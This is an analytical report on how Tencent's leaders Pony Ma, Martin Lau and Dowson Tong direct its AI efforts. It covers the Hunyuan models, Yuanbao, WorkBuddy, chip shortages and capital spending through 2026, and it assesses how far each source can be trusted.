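# Tencent's leaders on AI: Pony Ma, Martin Lau and Dowson Tong

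## The three leaders and what each decides

Tencent is a Chinese internet company based in Shenzhen. It runs WeChat, the messaging and payment app known in mainland China as Weixin. It also publishes video games, sells advertising and rents out computing power through its cloud business. Tencent's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 1.42 billion monthly accounts on Weixin and WeChat combined and revenue of 751.8 billion yuan. About half of that revenue came from games, social networks and subscriptions, 31% from payments and business services, and 19% from advertising. In the same report, the chairman told shareholders that these older businesses fund AI.

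Three executives hold most of the authority over AI at Tencent. Pony Ma (Ma Huateng), the chairman and chief executive, sets the direction. Martin Lau (Liu Chiping), the president, runs the company day to day and answers most of investors' questions about AI. Dowson Tong (Tang Daosheng) heads the Cloud and Smart Industries Group (CSIG), which sells cloud computing and AI to other businesses.

### Titles and powers

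Ma co-founded Tencent in 1998. Tencent's profile page *MA Huateng (Pony Ma)* credits him with leading the company's "strategic development, overall direction, and management". He is the only Tencent executive with a vote on its eight-member board.

Lau joined Tencent from Goldman Sachs in 2005 as chief strategy and investment officer and became president a year later, according to Tencent's *LAU Chi Ping (Martin Lau)*. He is no longer a director. Tencent's *Annual Report 2006* dates his appointment as executive director to 21 March 2007, and *Chi Ping Lau*, a page on the investor-data site Zonebourse, dates his departure from the board to 17 May 2023. He is still president and still chairs the company's Investment Committee, on which Ma is an ordinary member.

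Tong talks about AI both as a salesman to companies and as the manager of Tencent's main chatbot, Yuanbao. Tencent's *TONG Taosang (Dowson Tong)* lists him as chief executive of CSIG, its cloud and industry business, while Tencent's *Our People* lists him as its president, though the difference doesn't seem to matter. He joined Tencent in 2005, according to Singapore FinTech Festival's *Dowson Tong*, and has led the cloud and industry business since October 2018, according to One Giant Leap's *Dowson Tong*. For most of the time since then, he sold technology to banks, hospitals, carmakers and shops. In 2025 Tencent also put him in charge of several consumer products, including Yuanbao, a web browser and Tencent Docs. He also leads the work on WorkBuddy, the company's AI agent for office tasks.

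### Who builds the models

On 17 December 2025 Tencent named Yao Shunyu its chief AI scientist. Yao had joined OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2024 and worked there on AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks for users. According to Caixin Global's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026), Yao reports to two people. As chief AI scientist, he is part of the chief executive's office and reports directly to Lau. As head of the departments for large language models and AI infrastructure, he reports to Lu Shan, who runs the Technology and Engineering Group, the division in charge of Tencent's data centres and networks. EyeShenzhen (2026) describes the same two reporting lines.

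The new infrastructure department is responsible for developing the platforms on which Tencent trains and runs its models, according to an internal announcement quoted by The Key Executives. So Yao controls both the research on language models and much of the infrastructure it depends on. A later item, 0dev's *Tencent Merges Hunyuan LLM and Multimodal Teams Under AI Scientist Shunyu Yao*, reports that Tencent combined its language teams with those that work on images and other media, again under Yao. That item is weak evidence for a reorganisation of this size, and the two reporting lines of December 2025 are much better supported.

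Lau therefore has direct access to the person who makes Tencent's models, which is a good reason to give weight to what he tells investors about when the next one will be released. Tong doesn't have that direct access. The products he manages use models from another division, and because he sells cloud services, he has a commercial interest in offering other companies' models too. Allen Zhang (Zhang Xiaolong), president of the Weixin Group, runs WeChat, so an AI assistant inside the app is part of a product that none of the three runs directly.

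### The products, and training versus inference

Tencent needs computing power both to train AI models and to run them. In training, engineers pass enormous quantities of text or other data through a neural network and adjust its internal numbers until its output improves. This ties up many advanced chips at once, before the public sees the model. Running the finished model to answer users is called inference. Each answer costs very little, but the total cost rises with every request. Companies measure this use in tokens, the small units of text or other data that a model reads and produces.

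The distinction between training and inference matters at Tencent because they need different chips. On the earnings call of 18 November 2026, Lau told investors that limits on the supply of advanced chips could delay the company's next model, while Chinese suppliers could fully support inference. *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力* (郑, 2026), a Yicai article, reports both remarks.

Hunyuan, which Tencent now usually shortens to Hy, is the company's family of large AI models. Tencent released the latest, Hy4, in November 2026, along with Hy4 flash, a version that costs less to run. Tencent's consumer chatbot app, Yuanbao, runs both Hunyuan and models from DeepSeek, another Chinese AI company.

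WorkBuddy, which carries out office tasks, came out in March 2026. By early November it had more than ten million daily users, who consumed over 100 trillion tokens a day. Many of its models come from other companies. Xiaowei, the assistant inside WeChat, was still being tested that November with a limited group of about 30 million daily users. Tencent's managers said they meant to open it to all 1.4 billion WeChat users and expected to afford this because Xiaowei uses a specialised model that is cheap to run. They said that even at full scale, Xiaowei would cost less per quarter than Yuanbao had in a quarter earlier in the year.

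Tencent's accounts group Hunyuan, Yuanbao, WorkBuddy, Xiaowei and the programming tool CodeBuddy as "new AI products", according to 智东西's *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026). The company reports its operating profit with and without them. The figure without them covers Tencent's older businesses, including any gains from AI in advertising or games.

### Who speaks on earnings calls

Four executives usually present Tencent's results to investors. On the March 2026 call, Ma gave a short overview, Lau reviewed strategy, James Mitchell reviewed the business lines and John Lo, the chief financial officer, went through the accounts (AllMind, *Q4 2025 Tencent Holdings Ltd Earnings Call*). The split can vary slightly, and on the call for the third quarter of 2025, Lau and Mitchell shared the business review (AllMind, *Q3 2025 Tencent Holdings Ltd Earnings Call*, introduction).

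Mitchell's remarks are the ones most easily misattributed to Lau. He is chief strategy officer, joined in 2011 from Goldman Sachs, and oversees strategic planning, acquisitions, investments and investor relations, according to Tencent's *James Mitchell*. He and Lau often address different aspects of the same question. In November 2026, Mitchell explained when Tencent's advance payments for equipment would fall, and Lau then argued that the spending would pay off later. On chips, Mitchell said he had seen no harm to the cloud business from the limits on supply, and Lau said that training would suffer. Attributing both men's remarks to "Tencent's president" would make Lau seem to contradict himself. 郑 distinguishes the two speakers on these points but credits some of the remarks on Xiaowei only to "management", and nobody can safely assign those to one speaker without the recording.

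Tong was not among the executives on that call. 东方财富网's *腾讯业绩会重申组织重构 预计2028年投资压力缓解* (2026) lists Ma, Lau, Mitchell and Lo as the participants. So Lau told investors about WorkBuddy's sales, although Tong leads the product.

### How far to trust each kind of record

The most reliable statements are in Tencent's filings with the Hong Kong stock exchange. PricewaterhouseCoopers audits the annual accounts. The auditor reviewed the quarterly figures in 腾讯控股's *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三个月及九个月业绩公布* (2026), a lighter check based on questions and analysis, and the board's audit committee also reviewed them. These checks give much more assurance about the revenue and profit figures than about the commentary around them. In that announcement, Tencent first says it believes WorkBuddy is the largest AI application in China by token use, then states this as fact a few lines later.

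Tencent's filings also contain most of the quotations from Ma that newspapers print when the company reports results. Free Malaysia Today's *China tech giant Tencent logs 16% jump in annual net profit* (2026), for example, quoted his signed statement in the annual report on how AI had improved advertising and games. Such prepared text is good evidence of Tencent's official position but weaker evidence of how Ma talks or what worries him.

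The executives say more on earnings calls, which allow follow-up questions, than in the filings, but the figures they give need careful reading. Lau said in November 2026 that WorkBuddy's gross revenue over the previous seven days came to more than $500 million at a yearly rate, or roughly $10 million for the week. 卫夕指北 (2026), in *小微日活3000万*, pointed out that the week fell close to the launch of Hy4 and the end of a free offer, when use was probably at a peak. The same commentator noticed the word "gross" in the English original. Gross revenue includes money that Tencent has to pass on to the suppliers of other companies' models, and Lau did not say how much that was.

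Transcripts can introduce errors. AllMind prints two versions of the March 2026 call. Where one has Ma mentioning Yuanbao, the other has "UMBO", and it changes his "cloud-type products" to "Claude-type products", as if he had named a competitor's model. Both have him introducing "the first quarter" and then reading out revenue of 194 billion yuan, which is the fourth-quarter 2025 figure in the filed accounts. Translation can take the wording further from what the speaker said, and Longport marks its transcript of the call for the third quarter of 2025 as "translated with AI assistance". Figures from a call are easy to check against the filing, but exact phrases are harder to check, so a striking one is worth confirming in a second source.

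Shareholder meetings are harder to document. Tencent files the vote results, but Ma's and Lau's answers to questions from the floor generally become public through reporters, who choose and often translate the lines they print. Conference talks tend to have the opposite problem, because the company itself may publish the account. Tencent Cloud (2026) issued a press release on Tong's remarks at the World Economic Forum in Davos that January, in which he said that "there are many different types of models that serve different purposes" and that customers want choices. There is no reason to doubt that he said or meant this, but he heads a business that sells access to many models and would be expected to say it.

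Speeches to staff are the least guarded of these records and the hardest to attribute. Every year on 11 November, the anniversary of Tencent's founding, its top managers address all employees at a meeting called LinkTime. In 2026 they urged staff to treat AI as a matter of survival. Two days later the financial news service Yicai (第一财经) published *腾讯谋变 马化腾要求员工适应AI变化* (2026), a report relayed from the *Securities Times* that quoted Ma by name. He told staff that the wave had really come charging in, that nobody could go on sitting and admiring it, and that, frankly, it was already a little late.

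Tencent published its own notes of the meeting on 16 November. By then, the speech had set off speculation about layoffs, according to TechNode's *Tencent publishes all-hands notes urging teams to rebuild their businesses around AI* (2026). In the preface to the notes, reproduced in 杨's *腾讯总办号召 AI 时代再创业，官方公布原文* (2026), the company complained of far-fetched outside guesses. Tencent presents the notes as the work of its top management office (*zongban* in Chinese), the circle of senior executives around Ma and Lau, without identifying individual speakers. In the text carried by 凤凰网科技's *腾讯28周年司庆讲话全文* (2026), the company attributes one thought jointly to "Pony and Martin", that it is an honour to take part in so large a technological change. The text also includes the remark about the wave, in smoother wording and without a name attached, but the admission about being late has gone from the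 passage.

Press reports then attributed the text inconsistently. 21世纪经济报道's *腾讯发文：已到生死存亡时刻* (2026) reproduces the wave passage word for word as Tencent published it, but adds "Ma Huateng said" at the end and attributes the rest to the management office. Yicai Global's *Companies Must Embrace AI or Risk Being Left Behind, Tencent Execs Say* (2026) credits only "executives" and calls the text a transcript, although Tencent labelled it as notes.

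Ma very probably used the image of the wave, because a report with his name on it appeared three days before Tencent released anything. The polished wording is less certainly his, since Tencent's editors worked on it and had a rumour to quell. Tencent has named only the management office, as a body, as the author of the remaining lines, including those about keeping AI under human control.

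## Hunyuan, DeepSeek and the question of whether Tencent was late

Pony Ma made his best-known case for patience at Tencent's annual shareholder meeting in May 2023, about half a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Asked about AI, he said the company had at first seen it as the kind of opportunity the internet industry gets once in ten years, but now saw it as one that comes only every few hundred years, like electricity in the industrial revolution. Over that length of time, he said, bringing out the light bulb a month earlier wasn't very important. He thought it mattered more to have a solid base of algorithms, computing power and data, and even more to find practical uses for them. He also thought many companies were rushing in order to lift their share prices.

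Both English accounts rely on the Chinese news site The Paper, but they give different days for the meeting. *China’s Big Tech bosses take different business approaches towards generative AI* (Deng and Jiang) puts it on a Wednesday, and *Pony Ma* (Li, 2023) puts it on a Thursday. Wednesday 17 May is more likely, because Martin Lau left the board that day and directors normally step down at an annual meeting.

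The comparison is somewhat persuasive, because the month in which the light bulb came out doesn't matter now. But it only helps Tencent's case if the company used the extra time to build the foundations and rivals didn't win lasting customers in the meantime.

The delay was also longer than a month. Tencent introduced Hunyuan in September 2023 as a large AI model for industry, according to its *Generative AI for Business Center Stage* (2023). That was five months after Alibaba's model and nearly six after Baidu's, according to the business commentator 金错刀 in *“生死存亡”的腾讯，让马化腾笑不出来了* (2026). Tencent's Yuanbao app followed in May 2024, a full year after the consumer apps of Baidu and ByteDance.

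In January 2024 Ma told staff that Tencent could finally keep pace with the leading companies and that "at least we are not too behind", according to Reuters' *Tencent chief says gaming business under threat, catching up in AI*. He wanted them to use Hunyuan to make existing businesses more efficient rather than rush out AI products. He did not expect a massive "AI-native" application, one built around AI from the start, for another year or two.

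That forecast is easier to test than the light bulb comparison because it has a date. ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, passed 100 million daily users in February 2026, and the company had been working on its consumer app since 2023. Even if Ma was roughly right about when such an application would arrive, that was a reason to start building one early.

### Why Tencent borrowed DeepSeek's models

In January 2025 Yuanbao had 2.75 million monthly users and ranked ninth among Chinese apps of its kind, according to 金错刀. DeepSeek's models then became very popular. Tencent added them to Yuanbao and to WeChat's search, and kept developing Hunyuan.

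At the 2023 meeting, Li reported, Ma said that an excellent company concentrates on its strengths and doesn't waste energy on fields where others are more professional. He was talking about how to run a company in general, but the principle fits Tencent's use of DeepSeek two years later. Tencent's strength was its enormous audience, and with DeepSeek it could offer that audience a popular model at once.

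Tong argued at Davos that customers want a choice of models, and Tencent Cloud published his argument. He made it a year after the decision, so it is better evidence of how Tencent defends the policy than of why Tencent adopted it.

Tencent still had to pay to build its own model even though it used another company's. Bloomberg's *Tencent quickens AI spending after sales grew fastest since 2023* (2025) reported that in March 2025, soon after the DeepSeek boom, the company laid out plans to raise its AI spending sharply.

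Yuanbao gained users and ranked third among Chinese chatbots by late January 2026, although Sun (2026) described a wide gap between it and the top two, with Alibaba's Qwen catching up from behind. DeepSeek probably accounts for a good part of Yuanbao's growth, but Tencent also advertised the app heavily, and no available figure separates the two effects.

The risk was that Yuanbao would have little of its own to offer, because anyone who came to it for DeepSeek's answers could use DeepSeek's own app instead. *大喊“生死存亡”，马化腾终于坐不住了* (凤凰AI研究院, 2026) cites figures from the research firm QuestMobile showing that DeepSeek's app had 123 million monthly users in September 2026, more than three times Yuanbao's total. Tencent could also have lost a way to improve Hunyuan, since developers learn a great deal from how people use their model. Keeping both models in Yuanbao limited that danger.

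Tencent has also hedged by investing in companies that compete with Hunyuan. It was one of the earliest backers of Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, according to Deng (2026) in *Moonshot, DeepSeek and chips*. In July 2026 it joined a $3 billion funding round for Kling AI, Kuaishou's video-generation unit, and days later sold part of its long-held stake in Kuaishou. If Kimi beats Hunyuan, Tencent's stake in Moonshot gains value, but that doesn't improve Tencent's own models.

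Tencent's use of DeepSeek's models is firmly established, but whether it owns a stake in the company is less certain. One headline of Deng's article includes DeepSeek in Tencent's "growing AI empire", while the other, *From Moonshot to Enflame*, does not mention it. Tencent did not respond to a request for comment. One headline is weak evidence of a stake of unstated size, and it would be wrong to list DeepSeek beside Moonshot as a confirmed investment.

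### From "we acted slowly" to a leaking ship

Ma changed his assessment at the staff meeting of 26 January 2026. "We actually acted slowly," he said, according to 凤凰AI研究院. He also said Tencent's AI infrastructure was a weak spot and AI was the only business line currently worth heavy investment, according to Sun.

This admission damages the light-bulb argument more than any comparison of launch dates. In 2023 Ma had justified patience by the need to get algorithms, computing power and data right. Almost three years later, by his own account, Tencent's foundations were weak. US limits on chip exports explain some of that weakness, but they don't explain why Tencent then had to rebuild its training software and clean up its data.

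At one meeting in January, Ma both admitted that Tencent had been slow and defended its pace. His admission complicates the popular account among commentators of a steady slide from calm to panic. In 金错刀's version, Ma still says in January that Tencent has "its own considerations and pace", finds a leak in May and faces a matter of life and death in November. He seems to have believed that Tencent had lost time but that copying its rivals would not recover it. Yicai's *Tencent’s Ma Praises Alibaba’s Qwen Integration, Pulls Up ByteDance’s Doubao Phone* reports that he called Alibaba's work to connect Qwen to its other services "commendable" and criticised ByteDance for trying to embed Doubao in phone operating systems.

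Ma's plan for Yuanbao drew on an earlier success. In 2015 Tencent caught up with Alibaba's payment service by letting WeChat users send each other "red envelopes", the traditional new-year gifts of cash. For the 2026 holiday it gave away one billion yuan through Yuanbao, and Ma said he wanted to recreate that momentum (Sun, 2026). Tencent also added group chats that include the AI as a member, as Cheng (2026) described in *Tencent unveils AI-powered social feature amid intense competition*.

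The money attracted users only briefly. Yuanbao peaked at 50 million daily users on 16 February, the day Doubao passed 100 million, but Yuanbao's usage fell after the holiday. In June it had about 50 million users over the whole month. The comparison with WeChat was probably flawed from the beginning. People who receive money in WeChat have a reason to stay because their friends and their balance are there, while chatbot users can take the money and go back to Doubao.

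On 13 May 2026 a shareholder asked Ma whether Tencent had fallen behind in AI. Ma answered that a year earlier he had thought he was aboard the ship, but then found that it was leaking. Now he was standing on it but couldn't yet sit down, and he hoped it would go faster. He didn't say what the leak was. DeepSeek's models had just brought Yuanbao its new users in the spring of 2025, and he may well have meant that this success had hidden how weak Tencent's own model was.

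### Rebuilding Hunyuan

Lau told investors in March 2026 that Tencent had spent several months reorganising the Hunyuan team and rebuilding the whole infrastructure for pre-training and reinforcement learning, according to Longport's *From increasing spending to WeChat Agent*. In pre-training, a model learns general patterns from a vast body of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. Tencent had also improved its data. Lau said the aims were a more intelligent model and faster progress from one version to the next.

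Yao Shunyu, the chief AI scientist, gave a similar list for Hy3, the first product of this work: new infrastructure, better data and evaluation, and what he called "taste". In *Tencent Pushes Back on AI Lag Criticism, Calling AI a ‘Long-Term Game’*, Zheng and Liao present taste as an ability of the model. But the examples include hiring and the pace of development, so Yao more likely meant the judgment of the people building it.

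Tencent first released Hy3 as a preview, partly to find faults that standard tests had missed, and the full version was in Yuanbao and WorkBuddy by August. In a statement with that month's results, Ma said Hy3 was good value and widely usable, and that it laid the groundwork for later models to reach the industry's top level, according to 羊城派's *腾讯Q2营收2048亿元 马化腾解读AI布局* (2026). This implied that Hy3 had not yet reached that level. Three months later, he said Hy4 had reached the top level among Chinese models.

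Hy4 came out in stages:

| Model | Release in 2026 | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 preview | 28 August | 770 billion | 49 billion |
| Hy4 | 4 November | same as preview | same as preview |
| Hy4 flash | 16 November | 224 billion | 12 billion |

Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts. Hy4 uses only a small share of its parameters for each token, about 6% in the preview, so it is far cheaper to run than its total size suggests. Tencent (2026) released the preview for download, and it can take more than a million tokens of input at a time.

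For the November release, the team kept Hy4 the same size but trained it much more and taught it to interpret images. Its hallucination rate fell from 12.95% to 7.2%, according to IT168's *腾讯Q3财报* (2026). Hy4 also ranked first among Chinese models on Agent Arena, which is based on success in real tasks and user satisfaction. Hy4 flash may matter more commercially, because it did slightly better overall than the preview on Tencent's internal test at a thirteenth of the cost per task.

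Most of these results come from the company, but the Hunyuan team also acknowledged weaknesses in a public question session on Reddit on 21 November. It said that Hy4 often "overthinks", producing needlessly long chains of reasoning, and that the model's creative writing needs work. Yicai's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* also reported that ByteDance and Moonshot were moving towards a trillion parameters, and that Tencent planned a much larger successor. Lau had warned three days earlier that chip shortages might delay it.

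The team said in the same session that it no longer chases leaderboards and had left out some familiar benchmarks because most models now score near the maximum. That is a fair reason to omit them, but the claim about leaderboards is slightly at odds with a results announcement that began its account of Hy4 with a leaderboard position. That ranking is based on real tasks, though, which makes it harder to game than an exam-style benchmark.

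### Tong's question to Yao

On 5 June 2026, Tong and Yao talked on stage for about 45 minutes at Tencent Cloud's AI conference in Beijing. Tong asked Yao outright whether Tencent had been slow in AI.

Yao replied that AI was a long-term game whose second half was only starting, and compared the moment to personal computers in the 1970s. He didn't expect ChatGPT and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to be the only super apps, which he said would be "a very bleak world." Detours were normal, he said, and what mattered was honesty about shortcomings and patience in fixing them, as Deng (2026) reported in *Tencent’s AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a ‘long-term game’*. His argument is close to Ma's light bulb comparison, though Yao had joined too recently to be blamed for the delay. He argued only that Tencent still had time to recover, which doesn't quite answer whether it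 had been slow.

Tong gave a more specific answer in an interview the same day. He said Tencent is in so many businesses that it can hardly lead in all of them, but that the market generally agreed it had reacted fastest in the "lobster" craze of early 2026, a rush for AI agents. 凤凰网科技 published both remarks.

The conversation was more informative about Tencent's method, which the company calls "co-design". The people who build models and the people who build products work as one team, and Ma had told staff in January to organise around this approach. Tong explained why AI calls for it by comparing older software to a menu, from which users picked functions that the company had prepared. With a chatbot, the company doesn't know what people will ask, so the product can only be as good as the model's ability to understand them.

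According to 半月谈's transcript, Yao said that pre-training comes first and is not tied to any particular product. The developers then need tests that resemble real use, because benchmark questions tend to be long and exact, whereas real users type a vague sentence or two and keep asking follow-up questions. Tong recalled that early versions of Yuanbao had trouble following instructions over several turns. Finally, skills developed for one product carry over to others. By working with Yuanbao, the team made Hunyuan better at conversation and search, and those abilities then helped WorkBuddy, because even a programming agent has to search and follow instructions.

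If Yao is right, Tencent's many products are an advantage that a pure model company would struggle to copy, and the best argument for keeping Hunyuan while DeepSeek attracted the users. The evidence so far is mixed. Many users hit their limits on Hy4's first day in WorkBuddy, and Tencent had to expand capacity tenfold. But users were leaving Yuanbao during the summer when the improved Hy3 arrived.

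### Chatbots, office agents and WeChat

By September 2026, Yuanbao was far behind the leading chatbots. According to QuestMobile, Doubao had 419 million monthly users, Qwen 158 million and DeepSeek 123 million. Yuanbao had 37 million, a quarter fewer than in June, and its users opened it about half as often as Doubao's did. Qwen, which had been catching up with Yuanbao in January, now had more than four times its users. Yuanbao is still many times larger than before it adopted DeepSeek, but it has lost ground to its rivals despite the billion yuan Tencent spent trying to beat them.

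WorkBuddy is the strongest evidence that Tencent was not late. By September, six months after its release, it had 32 million monthly users, the most of any Chinese office agent in QuestMobile's count. Lau said its third-quarter revenue was more than five times its second-quarter revenue. 郑 reported that its annualised rate of over $500 million was more than double that of Tencent Meeting, the video-conferencing service Tencent launched seven years ago. That rate is subject to the qualifications about gross revenue and a busy launch week, and it would still be only about half of one per cent of Tencent's total revenue, but Tencent entered this market early and has paying users.

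Xiaowei is harder to judge. On 18 November, Tencent's head of public relations disclosed for the first time that it had 30 million daily users, according to 凤凰网科技's *腾讯张军谈Q3财报* (2026). That is nearly as many people in a day as Yuanbao has in a month, even though Xiaowei's test was open to only a small share of WeChat's users. Some people may simply have been trying a new button, and Tencent has published nothing on how often they return. On the November call, managers described Xiaowei as a "multiplier" that might add 10% or 20% to WeChat's yearly revenue of several hundred billion yuan. Lau expected it to be far more capable in about 18 months and eventually as powerful as Meta's Muse.

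Tencent was late with its own model and with a consumer chatbot, and the second delay has hurt it because users who settled on Doubao mostly stayed there. It was not late with office agents. Ma's bet in 2023 that uses would matter more than launch dates looks much better for WorkBuddy than for Yuanbao. In June, 财经 magazine asked whether Tencent had been slow and described its approach as gradual repair, in contrast to the rapid push from the top at ByteDance and Alibaba. By November, Ma was no longer satisfied with that approach.

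### Half army, half navy

Ma and Lau did most of the talking at LinkTime on 11 November 2026, where Ma warned that the wave had arrived. They compared the established businesses to an army that holds its ground and the new AI businesses to a navy. They said staff had to carry supplies to the ships and find out which soldiers could fight at sea.

Within a day, the leaders' remarks about half the staff were circulating online as a plan to lay off half of Tencent's employees. Accounts differ on what the leaders said. A person close to Tencent told the *Securities Times* that half the staff would defend the core businesses and make them more efficient, while the other half explored products built around AI. In notes Tencent published five days later, the split was within the core businesses, where half the people would hold the line and half would fight new battles. 凤凰AI研究院 reported that Ma said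 the navy needed 50% of the people transferred to it.

The company's head of public relations denied it, saying that the 50% illustrated how the organisation would change and was not a target for cuts. Other evidence supports him. In the *Securities Times* account, Ma hoped to move faster with the existing workforce, and Lau had told shareholders in May that there was "definitely no plan for mass layoffs". None of the three versions of the army and navy image involves anyone leaving the company.

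Managers have more reason to worry. Tencent's notes call for small teams and a flatter organisation, and say the company may not need as many management posts in future. Yicai reported that the notes also criticise middle managers who pass messages along, don't want to move and hold on to their territory. In this view, junior staff are keen to use AI but the old structure holds them back.

Tencent had already tried the remedy on Hunyuan. According to 金错刀, researchers there used to report to a team leader, who reported to a director, but now they report directly to a project head. Tong has said that small teams also run many products like WorkBuddy.

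## Chips and capital spending

Ma also gave staff a financial reason for the upheaval. At LinkTime he said that Tencent had previously run only asset-light businesses and was now running an asset-heavy one, which called for different finances and a different organisation, according to the *Securities Times*. A messaging app can gain millions of users with little new equipment, but an AI service needs more computing power as use grows, and Tencent pays for much of it in advance.

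In the third quarter of 2025, Tencent's capital spending, the money it commits to long-lived assets such as chips and data centres, was 13.0 billion yuan, 24% less than a year earlier. Tencent (2025) reported that it held 102.4 billion yuan more in cash than it owed. A year later, quarterly capital spending had risen to 81.4 billion yuan, and the company owed more than it held in cash.

### Enough chips, but not for customers

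On the November 2025 earnings call, an analyst asked Lau whether such low spending might let more aggressive companies win the market for AI applications. Lau said Tencent had enough GPUs, the chips most used for AI, to meet its internal needs. He didn't think the company was really falling behind, according to Wallstreetcn's *Tencent conference call* (2025).

The chip shortage hurt Tencent's cloud customers. "When AI chips are actually in short supply, we actually prioritize internal use," Lau said (Mo and Goh, *China's Tencent says chip shortage curbs cloud growth despite strong Q3 results*). He added that cloud revenue would otherwise be growing faster (Sun, *Tencent Says It Has Sufficient GPUs for HunYuan Model*). Tong's cloud division could rent out only the chips that Tencent's own teams didn't need.

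Tencent also told investors on that call that its capital spending for 2025 would be below its guidance. Lau said the supply of chips had changed, not the company's AI strategy or its forecast of demand. Wallstreetcn's machine-translated transcript gives the guidance as a "low single-digit percentage" of revenue, which can't be right, because spending for the year came to about 10.5% of revenue and was still below the guidance.

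Few analysts minded at the time. Morningstar's *Tencent Earnings* noted that advertising growth had sped up to 21% despite the limits on buying GPUs. Citi's analysts wrote that "the only possible disappointment if any would be the capex", as quoted in *Tencent Posts Strong Profit, Revenue Growth on Game Demand, AI Push*.

On 18 March 2026 Lau spoke more openly about the effects of the chip shortage. He said capital spending in 2025 had fallen short of Tencent's internal plans because advanced AI chips were hard to buy. It was about 79 billion yuan, barely above the 77 billion of 2024. He also said Tencent had bought back a lot of its shares in 2025 because it couldn't get chips, and that if it could get them in 2026 it would buy fewer shares and more equipment. 凤凰AI研究院 reported these remarks and said Tencent's share price had its biggest one-day fall in almost a year the next day.

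Tencent could have had enough chips for its internal needs while buying fewer than it had planned, but what counted as enough depended on how much it was trying to do. In November 2025 it was running a modest chatbot and had not finished rebuilding Hunyuan. Two months later Ma told staff that AI infrastructure was a weak spot.

Tencent had also been more cautious than ByteDance and Alibaba in buying computing power, according to 中国企业家's *“腾讯到了生死存亡”，马化腾亮牌* (2026). The magazine reports that Ma said in January that Tencent's judgement on AI had run nine months to a year behind its peers'. A company that orders late in a shortage gets fewer chips, so Tencent probably caused some of the shortfall that Lau blamed on the market.

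### Where the cash went in 2026

Tencent was buying heavily by the second quarter of 2026. Its capital spending in the first half of the year exceeded the total for 2025, and its third-quarter spending was 527% higher than a year earlier. Analysts had expected 55.4 billion yuan for that quarter, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯第三季度资本开支同比增长超500% 国产算力链迎战略机遇期* (2026).

| 2026, billion yuan | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
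|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | 31.9 | 52.8 | 81.4 |
| Free cash flow | 56.7 | −13.8 | −69.1 |
| Cash minus debt at quarter's end | 146.9 | 58.2 | −13.7 |
| Cost of new AI products to operating profit | 8.8 | 10.5 | 15.2 |

Free cash flow is the cash a business earns minus its capital payments and certain other payments. Tencent's was minus 69.1 billion yuan in the third quarter, 韦 (2026) reported in *腾讯三季度资本开支升至814亿元，大额算力预付款拖累自由现金流*. Its operations generated 2.6 billion yuan, and it paid 65.1 billion for capital spending, 4.6 billion for media content and 2.0 billion for leases. The 65.1 billion is lower than the 81.4 billion of capital spending Tencent recorded because it pays for equipment after recording it. Mitchell said in 2025 that server suppliers typically give Tencent 60 days to pay.

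Operating cash flow fell to 2.6 billion yuan from 52.7 billion a quarter earlier because Tencent had paid in advance for large amounts of computing power, not because its games and advertising businesses had collapsed. Tencent includes those prepayments in operating cash flow rather than in capital spending. Without them, it said, free cash flow would have been positive, at 16.9 billion yuan. The prepayments must therefore have come to about 86 billion yuan, more than Tencent paid for capital spending in the same quarter.

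Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026) treats "cash capex" and "prepayments" as the same thing, so Mitchell appears to have predicted in November 2026 that one sum would both fall and stay near its peak. He was almost certainly talking about two separate sums. Prepayments should shrink because Tencent has now signed the long-term contracts it wanted, and in some quarters money may even come back. Payments for capital spending should stay near their peak through 2027.

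Tencent has paid for all this partly by borrowing. Its debt rose from 251.0 billion yuan at the start of the year to 380.1 billion by September, and in October it issued another $1.8 billion and 26 billion yuan in notes. Buybacks fell to about HK$7 billion in the third quarter, as Lau had said they would. 卫夕指北, who compiled these figures, saw no danger in the debt, and that seems right, because Tencent's stakes in listed companies alone were worth 505.4 billion yuan.

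### What the new AI products cost

Tencent's non-IFRS operating profit, which excludes items such as share-based pay, was 68.1 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026. Without the new AI products, it would have been 83.3 billion yuan, so those products reduced profit by 15.2 billion yuan after counting any revenue they brought in.

Total operating profit fell 6% over the year, while profit without the new products rose 8% to 83.3 billion yuan. The older businesses earned about 6 billion yuan more than a year earlier, but the new products cost almost 11 billion more. A year earlier, total operating profit was 72.6 billion yuan. The 8% growth implies that profit without the new products was then about 77 billion, so those products cost roughly 4.5 billion.

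Most of the 15.2 billion went to developing the products rather than running them. 卫夕指北 calculated that the new products made a gross loss of about 2 billion yuan, counting only the direct costs of providing them. Research and development spending rose 42% to 32.4 billion, while sales and marketing rose only 6%. Lau said on the call that Yuanbao had been less successful than Tencent expected and that the company had sharply cut spending on the app.

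In March Lau said Tencent had spent 18 billion yuan on new AI products in 2025 and would at least double that in 2026. The operating cost for the first nine months was 34.5 billion yuan, so if he was using the same measure, Tencent had nearly reached 36 billion with a quarter to go.

The 83.3 billion still includes the effects of AI, both good and bad, on Tencent's older businesses. Gross margin in advertising fell from 57% to 52% over the year. In its third-quarter filing, Tencent attributed the fall to the costs of running AI and of content for its short-drama service. Advertising revenue grew 19%, partly because AI improved the targeting.

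### The American rule and Chinese chips

On 16 November 2026, two days before Tencent's results, the US Commerce Department released a rule on advanced chips that took effect on 19 November. Chipmakers and exporters now need a licence to sell advanced chips to data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Ganglani (2026), in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*. Data centres outside China also need a licence to supply a Chinese company with large amounts of computing power. 卫夕指北 gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, a US government measure of processing performance. About 760 Nvidia H100 chips provide that much, far too few to train a leading model quickly.

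Earlier US rules restricted what Chinese companies could import, but those companies could still train a model abroad and run it at home. The new rule mostly closes that route. 中国企业家 wrote that Nvidia had also reportedly stopped selling its H200 chip to China.

Lau called the rule "unfortunate" and said it "sets everyone back in China." Tencent can now get less computing power, whether it rents abroad or builds its own, so the next Hunyuan model may take longer. Tencent had been releasing a major version about every two months, and investors had expected Hy5 around the new year. Lau thought that in the long run the limits would speed up China's chip industry and every Chinese company would come to rely on it.

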